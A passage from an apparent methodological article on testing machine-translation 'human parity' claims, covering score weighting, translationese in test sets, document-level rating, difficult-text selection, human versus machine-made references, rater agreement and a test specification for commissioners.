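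A ranking with more clusters is not necessarily more accurate either. The second group's ESA scores separated the entrants well but put the human reference third, while the RATE averages put it first.

### How dimensions and weights decide the winner

RATE's average gives accuracy and fluency equal weight, and the human reference leads Dubformer by only 0.07 points. If accuracy has a share *a* of the weight, the lead is

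3.00 × (1 − *a*) − 2.84 × *a* = 3.00 − 5.84*a*

The human translation's lead over the machine disappears when *a*, the weight given to accuracy, reaches 0.514. With the same ratings, the human translation is slightly ahead when accuracy gets 50 per cent of the weight, and the machine is ahead at 55 per cent. The comparison with Claude is less sensitive to the weighting, because accuracy would need about 84 per cent of the weight for Claude to come out ahead.

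MQM has no explicit weights for accuracy and fluency, but its severity weights have a similar effect. RATE raters found almost twice as many errors of form (3.00 per segment) as errors of meaning (1.56), but they judged the errors of meaning more severe (3.89 on average, against 2.74 for form). Errors of meaning therefore dominate the score when a major error counts as much as five minor ones. When Popov and colleagues converted their marks into MQM penalties, the human reference came third with 9.38, behind Dubformer (8.21) and Claude (9.27).

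The weights can also favour a human translator. In the 2020 Chinese–English results, Human-B had the highest penalty for minor errors of all ten entrants but the second lowest for major ones. Counting only minor errors would have moved it from second place to last.

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, explain why a translator may be unable to maximize both accuracy and naturalness. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" means that my teacher is nice and that she is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. They define a system as perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell its translations, taken together, from texts originally written in the target language. They prove that the best accuracy a system can reach never rises, and may fall, as the required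 naturalness increases. A literal system and a freer human translator may therefore both be as good as possible, each at a different balance of accuracy and naturalness.

Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and naturalness on separate axes. If a parity test needs a single score, the evaluator should choose weights for the two that suit the texts, and do so before seeing any ratings. A medical leaflet needs a high weight on accuracy, while an advertisement may need more on fluency. Separate scores also show which quality has improved. When professionals rated literary translations that language models had revised, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found more reliable gains in fluency and style than in accuracy.

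### Style and the effect of a whole text

Raters who mark errors record faults but give no credit for good solutions. If one translator finds an equivalent for a pun and another replaces it with a plain, correct sentence, neither has made an error, so both score 0. The first may lose points for adding something not in the source. A flat narrative voice or a joke that takes too long may spoil a story without any single phrase being wrong. ESA's overall score leaves some room for such impressions, but raters still give it one segment at a time.

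Literary translation is the hardest test of error marking. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published human translations with machine output on 188 paragraphs in four language pairs. Students using MQM preferred the human translation in 42 per cent of cases, and did no better when they scored style and overall quality from 0 to 6. When the same students simply chose the best and worst of several translations, they preferred the human one in 81 per cent of cases. Professional translators using the 0–6 scale preferred it in 94 per cent. The professionals did not use MQM, so the study cannot show whether they would also have missed the difference with that method. Still, an evaluator who wants to claim parity for literary texts should add a question about the whole passage, such as which version the rater would rather keep reading.

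Zhang and colleagues consider a method better if it ranks the published human translation first. This assumption is sensible when the published translations are known to be good, but it cannot be the basis for choosing a method for a parity test, because it assumes the result of the test.

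## Choosing the source texts and how much context raters see

The result of a human assessment applies only to the texts raters saw and the errors they could notice in them. In 2018, two groups of researchers re-evaluated the translations that Microsoft had published with its parity claim. They separated the source texts by original language and let raters see more of each document. With these changes, raters judged the human translations better than the machine translations.

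### When the source text is itself a translation

Translations differ from texts originally written in the same language, and researchers call the distinguishing features translationese. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Antonio Toral and colleagues name three of these features. Translators tend to write simpler sentences than the original author (simplification), spell out what the author left implicit (explicitation), and prefer conventional wording (normalisation).

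These habits make a translated text easier to translate again. Suppose an English journalist writes that a minister "ducked the question", and a translator uses a plain Chinese phrase meaning "did not answer the question". A system translating the Chinese sentence into English then has no idiom to handle. If a Chinese journalist had written the sentence, it might have contained an idiom with no close English equivalent.

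Half the Chinese sentences in the test set behind Microsoft's claim had been translated from English. For WMT 2017, the organisers had collected about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,000 from English news, and translated each half into the other language so that one test set could serve both directions. Microsoft's system translated all 2,001 Chinese sentences into English, so it was translating half of them back into their original language. The human translators hired by Microsoft did the same, without seeing the original English.

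One of these sentences was originally written in English as "A front-row seat to the stunning architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library". Working from the Chinese version, the human translator wrote "Take a look of the astounding architecture", which has the wrong preposition, and the system wrote "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". The system's version is close to what the journalist wrote, but this is little evidence of how well it would translate text originally written in Chinese.

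Toral's team also found signs of simplification in the Chinese texts translated from English. They took samples of about 22,270 words from each half and calculated the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. It was 0.193 for the Chinese originals and 0.171 for the translations, so the originals had a more varied vocabulary.

### Splitting the Microsoft result by original language

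To test the effect on the parity claim, the team had five people rank the human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's output. Two were professional translators, and the other three were language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese with advanced English. Raters worked through each document in order and saw the previous and next source sentences. The sample contained 299 sentences from 41 Chinese articles and 204 from 8 English ones.

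The next table gives the TrueSkill scores, where higher is better.

| Translation | All sentences | Originally Chinese | Originally English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.587 | 1.939 | 0.772 |
| Microsoft | 1.231 | 1.199 | 1.059 |
| Google | −2.819 | −3.144 | −1.832 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 6,675 | 3,873 | 2,802 |

Raters judged the human translation significantly better than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese. On sentences translated from English, Microsoft's output ranked higher, but not significantly. The human translation was also significantly better over the whole sample, so the original language cannot be the only reason this study's results differed from Microsoft's. The new study also used different raters, had them rank the translations instead of scoring each one separately, and showed them neighbouring sentences as context.

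A reanalysis of Microsoft's ratings removes those other differences. Toral and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the translation, the original language and the sentence length, allowing for differences between raters and between sentences. On Chinese originals, the human translation led by about 5 points on the 0-to-100 scale (p = 0.06), and on sentences translated from English the lead disappeared. The human translation scored almost the same on both halves, while Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher on the translated half and Google's more than 10 points higher. When the team fitted the model to the Chinese originals alone, the human lead was significant at the 5 per cent level, so the mixed test set had hidden a difference that Microsoft's raters had recorded.

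However, the two halves differ in more than their original language. A Chinese speaker who checked the WMT translations from English found grammatical errors or mistranslated names in most of them. An English speaker found many errors in the human translations back into English, which the team suspected came from inexperienced translators or poorly corrected machine output. Weak human translations would also have helped the system on this half, so the 6 points do not measure the effect of translationese alone.

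An evaluator can avoid translationese in the source texts by using only texts originally written in the source language. Kocmi and colleagues report that WMT did this for every language pair in 2025. When judging an older claim, a reader should look for results broken down by the texts' original language, particularly if the evaluation used the same test set for both translation directions. Human reference translations also contain translationese, which affects BLEU scores even when every source text is an original.

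The ranking study also compared its two groups of raters on the texts originally written in Chinese. The professionals put the human translation 1.05 TrueSkill points ahead of Microsoft's, a significant lead. The researchers put it only 0.38 ahead, which was not significant, so Microsoft's system would have met Microsoft's definition of parity if only the researchers had rated it. The professionals also agreed with each other more often (κ = 0.25, against 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With two professionals and three researchers, this is limited evidence about professionals in general, but it is a reason not to assume that any bilingual person is a suitable rater.

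### Isolated sentences against whole documents

At about the same time, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the effect of context directly. It used only the WMT 2017 test set's 123 articles by Chinese authors, which averaged about 8 sentences each. It compared the human translation with the output of the Microsoft system, which had shared the top cluster with it in the original evaluation.

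The raters were professional translators recruited through the online marketplace ProZ, with at least three years of experience and good reviews from clients. Four judged adequacy by reading the Chinese text with both translations and choosing the one that better expressed its meaning. Four native English speakers judged fluency from the two translations alone. Both groups could declare a tie. Each rater worked on 55 whole documents and 120 isolated sentences and was paid US$188.75 on average.

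Five of the documents and 16 of the sentences were control items, in which one translation consisted mostly of shuffled words. The team replaced one rater who did badly on these. They also discarded the sentence judgments of four raters who had already rated documents containing some of the same sentences and might have remembered the context. This left 200 judgments of documents and 208 of sentences for each question.

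| Question | Unit | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Document | 37% | 11% | 52% | < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% | < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Document | 22% | 29% | 50% | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from sign tests, which exclude ties. On adequacy, the raters showed no significant preference when they judged single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole documents. On fluency, they preferred the human translation in both cases, and seeing whole documents mainly turned preferences for the machine translation into ties.

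It helps to compare the two conditions directly, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that context made the difference. Excluding ties, raters preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 adequacy choices for sentences (46 per cent) and 104 of 178 for documents (58 per cent). If all the choices were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred studies. But four raters judged the same 50 documents, so the choices were not independent, and one bad mistake could count against the system four times. The evidence for an effect of context is therefore good but weaker than the p-values suggest. For fluency, raters preferred the human translation in 62 per cent of choices for sentences and 69 per cent for documents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

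Läubli and colleagues were surprised that the machine did better on adequacy than on fluency. One possible reason is that most of the adequacy raters were native Chinese speakers, who may have accepted English that closely followed the Chinese wording. Läubli and colleagues also acknowledged that they had assumed from the start that the human translation was better. The experiment shows that the result depends on how much text raters judge at once, but deciding which result to believe requires examining the texts.

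### Errors that appear only across sentences

The team therefore looked at articles where raters had been divided over the sentences but clearly preferred the human translation of the document. One was a six-sentence article about a new app, 微信挪车. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only the sentence about "WeChat mobile" may assume that is the app's name and not mark it down, but a reader of the whole article would think it described several products, one of them from a different company.

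Raters who see sentences without context can also miss wrong pronouns and wrong translations of words with several meanings. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution, and a rater who sees no context has to accept either. Similarly, a rater may need to see the preceding sentence to notice that a linking word such as "however" or "therefore" is wrong.

Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence separately, so it could have kept the name of the app consistent only by luck. Many current systems can translate a whole document at once. When the WMT organisers collected translations from language models in 2025, GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the documents in one piece with the paragraph breaks intact, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95 per cent. Smaller models often failed, and the organisers had to give them separate paragraphs. Llama 3.1 8B managed only 27 per cent of the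 documents in one piece. The disadvantage that raters found in 2018 may therefore be much smaller for the best systems today, but raters need to see the whole document to judge this.

Some researchers doubt that context often affects ratings, as in Kim's (2025) re-examination of document-level evaluation, *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*. Even if that holds generally, rare changes can decide a parity test. When two translations are almost equally good, a few sentences in which the system refers to the wrong person may account for most of the remaining difference, and a rater without context will miss them.

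### The cost of showing documents

Document-level rating requires much more reading per judgment. Fifty articles of 8 sentences each yield 400 judgments if raters judge one sentence at a time, but only 50 if they choose between whole articles. Even all 123 Chinese articles in the WMT 2017 set would have provided only 123 separate items, and a test with fewer items is more likely to miss a real difference.

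WMT's solution is to show raters the document but have them score each segment. This produces more scores from the same reading, and a low score still shows where the problem is. However, segments from one document share an author, a subject and often a translator, so 100 segments from 5 articles are weaker evidence than 100 from 50 articles. In an extreme case, the English literary texts at WMT 2025 consisted of 85 segments from the first two chapters of one amateur story, so adding raters would not show how well a system translates other stories.

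Raters also need time to read. In 2025, with segments of roughly 100 words, the average time per segment ranged from 23 seconds for English to Ukrainian to 101 seconds for English to Italian. The Ukrainian average is 0.3 seconds per source word, which is hardly enough time to read the source and the translation, let alone compare them. Evaluators who display whole documents should therefore record how long raters spend on them, since raters may be ignoring the context.

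Raters get tired, which limits how much of a document they can assess. For the two language pairs that used MQM in 2025, the organisers cut documents at a paragraph boundary after at most 12 source sentences, and skipped a document if its first paragraph was longer than that. They divided the literary texts into pieces of the same maximum length and treated each piece as a separate document. Raters therefore could not notice inconsistencies, such as a changed name, between sentences more than 12 apart.

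For context, raters of spoken material in 2025 watched the original video, and raters of social media posts could see a screenshot of the conversation. For 2026, WMT planned to keep the document on the screen and to add instructions to each text, such as a glossary or a required level of formality. Ignoring an instruction would count as a translation error.

In a parity test, human translators and systems should receive the same material. For the Czech speech texts in 2025, they did not quite do so. Systems received the video and an automatic transcript containing recognition errors, while the human translators worked from a transcript that someone had corrected by watching the video. The systems could in principle have used the video too, but a system that translated only the supplied transcript had a worse source text. If a human translation wins under these conditions, part of its lead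 may come from the corrections to the transcript.

### Why easy texts produce parity

Even with original texts and full context, raters cannot tell two translators apart if the texts are so easy that both make few errors. Suppose a system makes serious errors twice as often as a human translator. On 500 easy segments, the human might make 5 serious errors and the system 10, a difference that could well be due to chance, so the test would end in a finding of parity. On 500 hard segments, the human might make 50 and the system 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

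Researchers call a test set saturated when the best systems score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. An evaluator who picks texts at random will pick mostly texts that current systems translate well, because such texts are the most common. When the language model developer Cohere trained a new translation system in 2026, an early version translated more than 90 per cent of the training documents without a major error.

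In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues at Cohere (2026) checked the 2024 and 2026 WMT test sets for saturation. They had people use ESA to mark errors in one strong system's output on both sets. The table gives the percentage of segments with at least one major error.

| Target language | WMT 2024 | WMT 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican Spanish | 14.2 | 34.9 | +20.7 |
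| Arabic | 19.7 | 34.9 | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6 | 28.9 | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9 | 37.1 | +14.2 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 6.6 | 17.5 | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6 | 13.9 | +6.3 |
| Simplified Chinese | 14.4 | 18.1 | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9 | 11.5 | −0.4 |
| Korean | 29.9 | 19.3 | −10.6 |
| Average | 15.8 | 24.0 | +8.2 |

The 2026 texts were harder in seven of the nine languages. For Italian the figure barely changed, and for Korean it fell by a third. The two sets of ratings are not perfectly comparable, because the raters worked in different months, alongside different systems, and with different labels on the scoring slider, and the groups of raters only partly overlapped. The developers argue that these differences hardly affected the marking of major errors, but the Korean result is a reason for some caution. The lead author, Tom Kocmi, also organises the WMT task and discloses this in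 the paper.

The developers call the 2024 set "nearly solved" for widely used languages. This is fair for French and Portuguese, where about one segment in 14 had a major error, but less convincing for German, where nearly one in four did. The check also did not include a human translation. Evaluators testing for parity need to know whether the texts can reveal a difference between human and machine translation, so it is worth having raters mark errors in both translations of a small sample before choosing the full test set.

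### How WMT selected difficult texts in 2025

The WMT organisers began selecting difficult texts automatically in 2025, using a method from *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella et al., 2025). The paper defines a text's difficulty by the quality of its translation. If raters give a system's translation of one text 60 points and its translation of another 90, the first text is harder for that system in that language. Evaluators need to know the difficulty before anyone has translated or rated the text, so a program has to predict it from the source alone.

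The program, Sentinel-src, is a neural model trained on ratings from earlier WMT evaluations. During training, it received the source text and the score that raters had given to a translation, but never the translation itself. It therefore learned which kinds of text tend to get low scores. The organisers used it as follows:

1. They collected more texts than they needed, all by authors writing in the source language. For English news, they took only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. For speech, they collected about 2,700 videos per language.
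2. Sentinel-src estimated the difficulty of each paragraph.
3. They averaged the paragraph estimates to get one figure for each document.
4. They kept the most difficult documents. For speech, they discarded 90 per cent.
5. They read the remaining texts and removed any that were garbled, since a text can be hard to translate simply because it makes no sense. About a third of the speech texts survived this check.

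They did this only for news, speech and social media, because they had too few texts of other kinds. They then chose the half of the finished test set on which the systems' translations differed most, and human raters judged only that half. This saves raters from scoring many nearly identical translations, but it also makes the test even less like ordinary text.

The predictions are only moderately accurate. Proietti and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of difficulty matched the order from human ratings, using a correlation that is 0 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect match. An earlier version of Sentinel-src reached 0.18, which means it picks the harder of two texts of different difficulty about 59 times in 100. Choosing the longer text gave a correlation of 0.12, and asking GPT-4o gave 0.08. The scores are low partly because a text's difficulty varies by language and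 translator, so even a perfect method that gave each text a single score could reach only 0.22.

The resulting test left the systems room to improve. For most source segments, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best system for a language pair often scored below that. For English–Estonian, the best system averaged 96.8 on the literary texts, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty, compared with 88.9 on social media, 83.0 on news and 71.0 on speech. Selection does not explain the whole gap, because transcription errors made the speech texts harder and raters who mark errors may overlook a flat literary style.

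### Do hard texts favour the human translator?

Selecting texts because machines translate them badly gives the human translator an advantage. Suppose a system and a human each make a serious error on 10 of 100 texts, but only 2 of those texts are the same. They are equally reliable over all 100 texts, but on a test made up of the 10 texts the system seriously mistranslated, the system fails on all 10 and the human on 2.

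The ratings from WMT 2024 suggest that humans and machines have trouble with different texts. Proietti and colleagues compared how difficult the same texts were for human translators and for four systems. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 between pairs of systems, and 0.11 to 0.14 between the human translators and a system. A text that is hard for one system is therefore more likely to be hard for another system than for a person. The gap is small, and some of it may arise because several people usually share the work on a human translation. But since Sentinel-src was trained mostly on ratings of machine translations, its selections should favour the human translators at least slightly.

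The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of such selection and shows how large the advantage can become. Released in September 2026, it contains 3,456 examples that volunteers wrote to defeat current systems. In one example, systems translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a word for female nurses. Each example comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy, and a language model checks whether it does. The organisers accepted an example only if all but two of about ten systems broke at least one rule and the contributor's own translation passed.

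On a selection of 911 examples, the human translations passed at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever model did the checking, while those of the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed at most 44 per cent of the time. The human score was bound to be high, because contributors could not submit an example without a passing translation. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked 22 other people to score the translations of 317 examples from 0 to 100. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 points and Gemini's 77.0. When they could see the rules, and so knew which problem each example contained, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1, which widened the human lead from 4 to 23 points.

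The benchmark is useful for finding what systems still get wrong, but its organisers say it is not meant to estimate the quality users normally get. For the same reason, it cannot show how far systems are from human parity.

WMT's selection is much milder. Sentinel-src is not given any translations, so it cannot pick out the sentences on which a particular system has failed. It can only favour texts with features that have caused trouble before, and many of those features also cause trouble for people. Kocmi and colleagues note that good human translations were especially hard to obtain in 2025 because the texts were difficult. The human translation reached the top cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. If the selection had strongly favoured human translators, they would probably have done better, although these results don't rule out a smaller advantage.

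Leaving out hard texts biases the test towards a finding of parity, because easy texts hide real differences between human and machine translations. A better design uses a random sample of the kind of text that the claim is about and a separate sample of difficult texts, and reports the results for each. For the difficult sample, selection criteria that do not depend on how machines have performed are safer, such as choosing opinion pieces over event reports or asking experienced translators which texts they would find hard.

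Evidence of parity is stronger when a system matches the human translation on texts chosen because machines struggle with them. If the human translation is better only on those texts, the evaluator has found a real weakness in the system but has not shown that it would do worse than a human translator on a client's ordinary documents.

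## Choosing the human translation and the raters

The human translation in a parity test is commissioned, paid for and delivered to a deadline. It may be one translator's first draft, a draft that a second person revised, or machine output that a translator corrected. Evaluators have called all of these "human", although two human translations can differ in quality by more than a system differs from one of them. Raters vary too, and the choice of translation or raters can determine whether the test finds parity.

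### What the phrase "human parity" leaves out

Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, objects to the phrase "human parity". Claims of parity rested on a few languages and on short news texts in a plain style, which a system can translate quite literally. Research papers mention these conditions, but their titles and the headlines that follow leave them out. The magazine TechRadar, for example, reported that Microsoft's AI translated Chinese "as well as a human translator". "Superhuman" is a term from games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won, whereas a text has no single correct translation.

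Poibeau also complains that such reports hide human work. The press celebrated a French edition of the textbook *Deep Learning* because a machine had translated it in 12 hours. Before the translation, people had marked the passages the system should leave alone, such as algorithms, and compiled a dictionary of 200 technical terms. Afterwards, experts spent ten weeks correcting the output.

Some of Poibeau's technical arguments are out of date because they assume systems that translate one sentence at a time. The point about hidden work still matters, and it also applies to the human translations used in a test. A system that matches a post-edited translation has matched a person and a machine working together, while one that matches an unrevised draft has matched something less than what a client who pays for revision receives.

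### Two professional translations of the same articles

Läubli and colleagues tested how much the choice of human translation matters by ordering a second one. Translation A is the professional translation that Hassan and colleagues used for Microsoft's parity claim. Translation B came from a different agency, which had a native English speaker check the text and edit it heavily for fluency. Professional translators compared B with A and with the output of Microsoft's system. The next table shows the percentage of judgments for each side.

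| Comparison | Question | Unit | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Adequacy | Sentence | 56.7 | 10.6 | 32.7 |
| A and B | Adequacy | Document | 64.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| A and B | Fluency | Sentence | 40.4 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| A and B | Fluency | Document | 34.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| B and machine | Adequacy | Sentence | 46.6 | 18.8 | 34.6 |
| B and machine | Adequacy | Document | 50.0 | 9.0 | 41.0 |
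| B and machine | Fluency | Sentence | 58.2 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| B and machine | Fluency | Document | 61.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 |

Raters found A significantly more adequate than B but found no significant difference in fluency. On whole documents, A led B by 37 points on adequacy and led the machine by 15. An evaluator who had bought only B would have found no significant difference in adequacy between B and the machine on whole documents, and could have claimed parity.

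For adequacy on single sentences, the percentages correspond to about 194 choices for B and 144 for the machine. A sign test that treats these choices as independent gives p = 0.008, although Läubli and colleagues say that raters did not prefer B to the machine here either. The case for parity between B and the machine therefore depends on the document ratings.

To find out what kinds of errors led to these preferences, a bilingual co-author marked errors in the same 150 sentences of each translation, without knowing which translation was which. The next table gives the number of sentences with at least one error of each type.

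| Error | A | B | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word that affects the meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The machine translation contained wrong words and misplaced words more often than either human translation. Translation B's main weakness was missing content, which Läubli and colleagues attribute to the editing for fluency. For example, one Chinese sentence reports that managers of the retailer Suning have recently been meeting Apple. Translation A keeps "in recent times" but opens awkwardly with "Insider disclosure revealed". Translation B reads well but drops the word "recently". The machine translation is complete and fairly natural, so it is arguably the best of the three for this sentence.

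Only one person marked the errors, so the counts are rough. But even A had an error in 54 per cent of the sentences, which shows that a professional translation is not a fixed standard of correctness.

Later WMT results confirm that professional references vary. In the rankings Kim and colleagues collected, the human translation from Chinese to English in 2023 came 12th of 16 entrants. For English to German in 2024, the two human translations came sixth and ninth of 19, with two systems between them.

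A flawed reference also distorts automatic scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced the names in references with other names, none of the metrics they tested reliably detected the change, and up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems switched order in the ranking.

### References made by machines

By 2026, references often came from machine translation rather than a human translator. For its task on automatic scoring that year, WMT announced that any references would be post-edited machine output or pseudo-references, which are machine translations that a program has selected. The data format labels each reference "human", "postedit" or "pseudo", and anyone who uses the test set should check this label first.

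Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, describe how they made the pseudo-references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human translation of any kind. The material comprised 3,277 documents. The final procedure had five steps:

1. Seven models translated the documents, most of them with several different prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document.
2. Three learned metrics scored each candidate by comparing it with the source text alone.
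3. A program removed candidates with damaged document structure and ranked the rest by MetricX, the metric that had agreed best with human ratings from 2025.
4. The program lowered the score of any candidate that appeared to be in the wrong language.
5. GPT-5.5 revised the selected translation if its score was among the worst for the language pair, and the program kept the revision if it scored at least as well. This happened for 29 documents.

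The team added the fourth step after an earlier version of the program had selected 154 documents that a language identifier flagged as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The metrics had rewarded fluent text without checking that it was in the right language. The corrected score is

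F = z − 3p

Here z is the candidate's MetricX score, in standard deviations above the average for that document's candidates, and p is the identifier's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language. In one case, a Russian translation had the highest z, 0.82. The identifier classified it as Russian with full confidence (p = 1), so its score fell to −2.18, and a Kazakh translation with 0.71 won.

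This penalty fixes the language but not the quality of the selection. When the team checked the metrics against human ratings from 2025, each metric picked the better of two translations only 56 to 58 per cent of the time. WMT's raters later scored the pseudo-references like any other entrant. On 1,363 segments that human translators had translated from scratch, the pseudo-references averaged 78.0 points and the human translations 83.7. On 1,470 segments with post-edited translations, the pseudo-references averaged 74.7 and the post-edited translations 80.5.

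The quality of a pseudo-reference depended heavily on which model produced it. The pseudo-references that the program chose from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about 2 points of the six strongest systems in the competition, while those it chose from models with downloadable weights scored 14 to 17 points below them.

A system that "matches the reference" in such a test has matched another machine translation, which raters here placed almost 6 points below human work. An automatic score is even harder to interpret, because it also rises with similarity to the models that supplied the references. GPT-5.5 produced 23 per cent of the pseudo-references. It scored highest on chrF, a relative of BLEU that compares sequences of characters, but came eighth in the human ratings.

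Pseudo-references can still be useful for ranking systems. On the segments that also had a translation from scratch, chrF rankings based on the pseudo-references correlated at 0.83 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for those based on the human translation. But a parity claim needs a human translation in the comparison.

Post-edited references have a milder form of the same problem, because they keep some of the machine's wording and some of its mistakes. The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* strongly favoured post-edited translations over translations from scratch, but translations from scratch ranked first in the human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed. If a report says only "human reference", readers can't tell which kind was used.

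### Who should rate

In the reassessment of Microsoft's claim, two professional translators rated the human translation significantly higher than the machine translation, but three language-technology researchers did not. This comparison doesn't separate expertise from native language, because one of the professionals was a native English speaker and all three researchers were native Chinese speakers. Native English speakers are more likely to notice small errors in English sentences.

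Other studies make it more likely that expertise itself matters. Freitag and colleagues found that professionals ranked human translations above systems that crowd workers had ranked as equal or better. Läubli and colleagues also cite a 2017 comparison across 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine output higher than professional translators did and corrected very little of it.

In the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, the same human translation ranked differently depending on who rated it. When the team converted each group's error marks into MQM penalties, the human translation ranked first of eight entrants with WMT's raters, fourth with the team's own evaluators and third with professional translators. The professionals used a different protocol from the other two groups, whose protocols were almost the same.

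Poibeau points out that non-professional raters may be more like the people who read news translations. This is a good reason to ask ordinary readers which version they find clearer or more pleasant. But most of them cannot check a translation against the source, so translators should still judge adequacy.

### How weakly raters agree

Even trained raters often disagree. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between raters in ESA scores from WMT 2025 for 14 language pairs and several types of text, such as news, literature and social media. They used Krippendorff's α, for which researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was below that for nearly every combination of language pair and text type, and it varied considerably between text types within the same language pair.

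The team also had professional annotators apply MQM twice to long web texts in 70 language pairs. Only a few pairs reached the threshold, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. Agreement was particularly low for pairs without English. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, it was close to zero or negative, no better than chance. For both pairs, a language model agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests that one round was faulty.

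Raters do not even agree on which translations are free of errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.10 for the MQM annotations of WMT 2023, 0.18 for the web texts and 0.47 for the ESA annotations of WMT 2025. Agreement is harder to reach on long segments, because one debatable comma in several paragraphs is enough for a rater to mark an error.

Raters agreed most on English to Egyptian Arabic, where α was above 0.90 for all types of text. About 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters gave these zero, as instructed. The language models that the team tested as raters had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores. A commissioner who replaces human raters with a model could therefore miss an error that readers would notice.

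This case also shows that α depends on the translations as well as the raters. Suppose random differences between raters have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true quality of the translations varies with a standard deviation of 30 points, α is about 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. If that standard deviation is only 5 points, α for the same raters is about 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. The translations in a parity test are often similar in quality, so α may be low even when the raters are careful. Almaghout and colleagues themselves doubt that 0.667 is a realistic threshold for this kind of work.

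Disagreement between raters, whatever its cause, makes a finding of "no significant difference" less informative. For example, a study might compare human and machine translations of 500 segments, with different people rating the two translations of each segment. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and α is 0.4, 60 per cent of the variance of 625 is noise, which is 375. With one rater per translation, this noise alone gives the average difference a standard error of √(2 × 375/500) = 1.2 points, so a real gap of 2 points would usually go undetected. Three raters per translation reduce this standard error to 0.7 points.

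Adding raters does not help if they all overlook the same errors. If a system makes 20 serious errors and a human translator makes 10, but raters notice only half of the errors in each translation, the measured difference is 5 errors instead of 10, and more ratings from similar people will not correct that figure. When agreement among raters is low and the test shows no difference, the result is best described as inconclusive.

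### Five recommendations and their cost

Läubli and colleagues drew five recommendations from their experiments:

1. Choose professional translators as raters.
2. Evaluate whole documents instead of isolated sentences.
3. Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Do not edit the human translation heavily for fluency.
5. Use texts originally written in the source language.

The team acknowledges that the first two are expensive. In the study by Popov and colleagues, professional translators took a median of 14.4 minutes to judge each translation of a news segment, compared with 3.8 minutes for social media. At the news rate, one rater would need about 45 hours to judge human and machine translations of 94 segments, and three raters would need about 135 hours in total.

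The third recommendation costs less, because fluency raters need to know only the target language. The fourth saves the cost of an extra edit, and the fifth mainly requires care in collecting texts. WMT adopted the second and fifth in 2019. All five are based on news translated from Chinese to English and on small groups of raters, but later studies of expertise and reference quality had similar findings.

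### A specification for commissioners

The specification below is for a test against professional translators who work without machine translation. If the claim is about post-edited translations, the commissioner should change the row on tools and write "post-edited" in the claim.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Brief | Two translators work independently on the same documents. They receive the same files, context and instructions as the system, and know who will read each text. |
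| Pay | The commissioner pays the usual professional rate, sets a deadline that leaves time for research and checking, and publishes both. |
| Revision | A second bilingual translator compares each translation with the source and corrects it. Nobody edits for fluency without consulting the source. The commissioner keeps the first drafts. |
| Tools | Translators may use dictionaries, glossaries and web searches, but no machine translation or language models. They confirm this in writing, and the evaluator compares their drafts with the output of common systems. |
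| Raters | Three professional translators judge both versions of every segment. They are native speakers of the target language, have passed a test on similar texts, and did not work on the translations. A separate group judges fluency without the source. |
| Blinding | Raters see unlabelled translations in random order, with identical formatting, and do not know how many are human. The evaluator fixes the method of analysis before learning which is which. |

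## Testing for a difference and testing for equality

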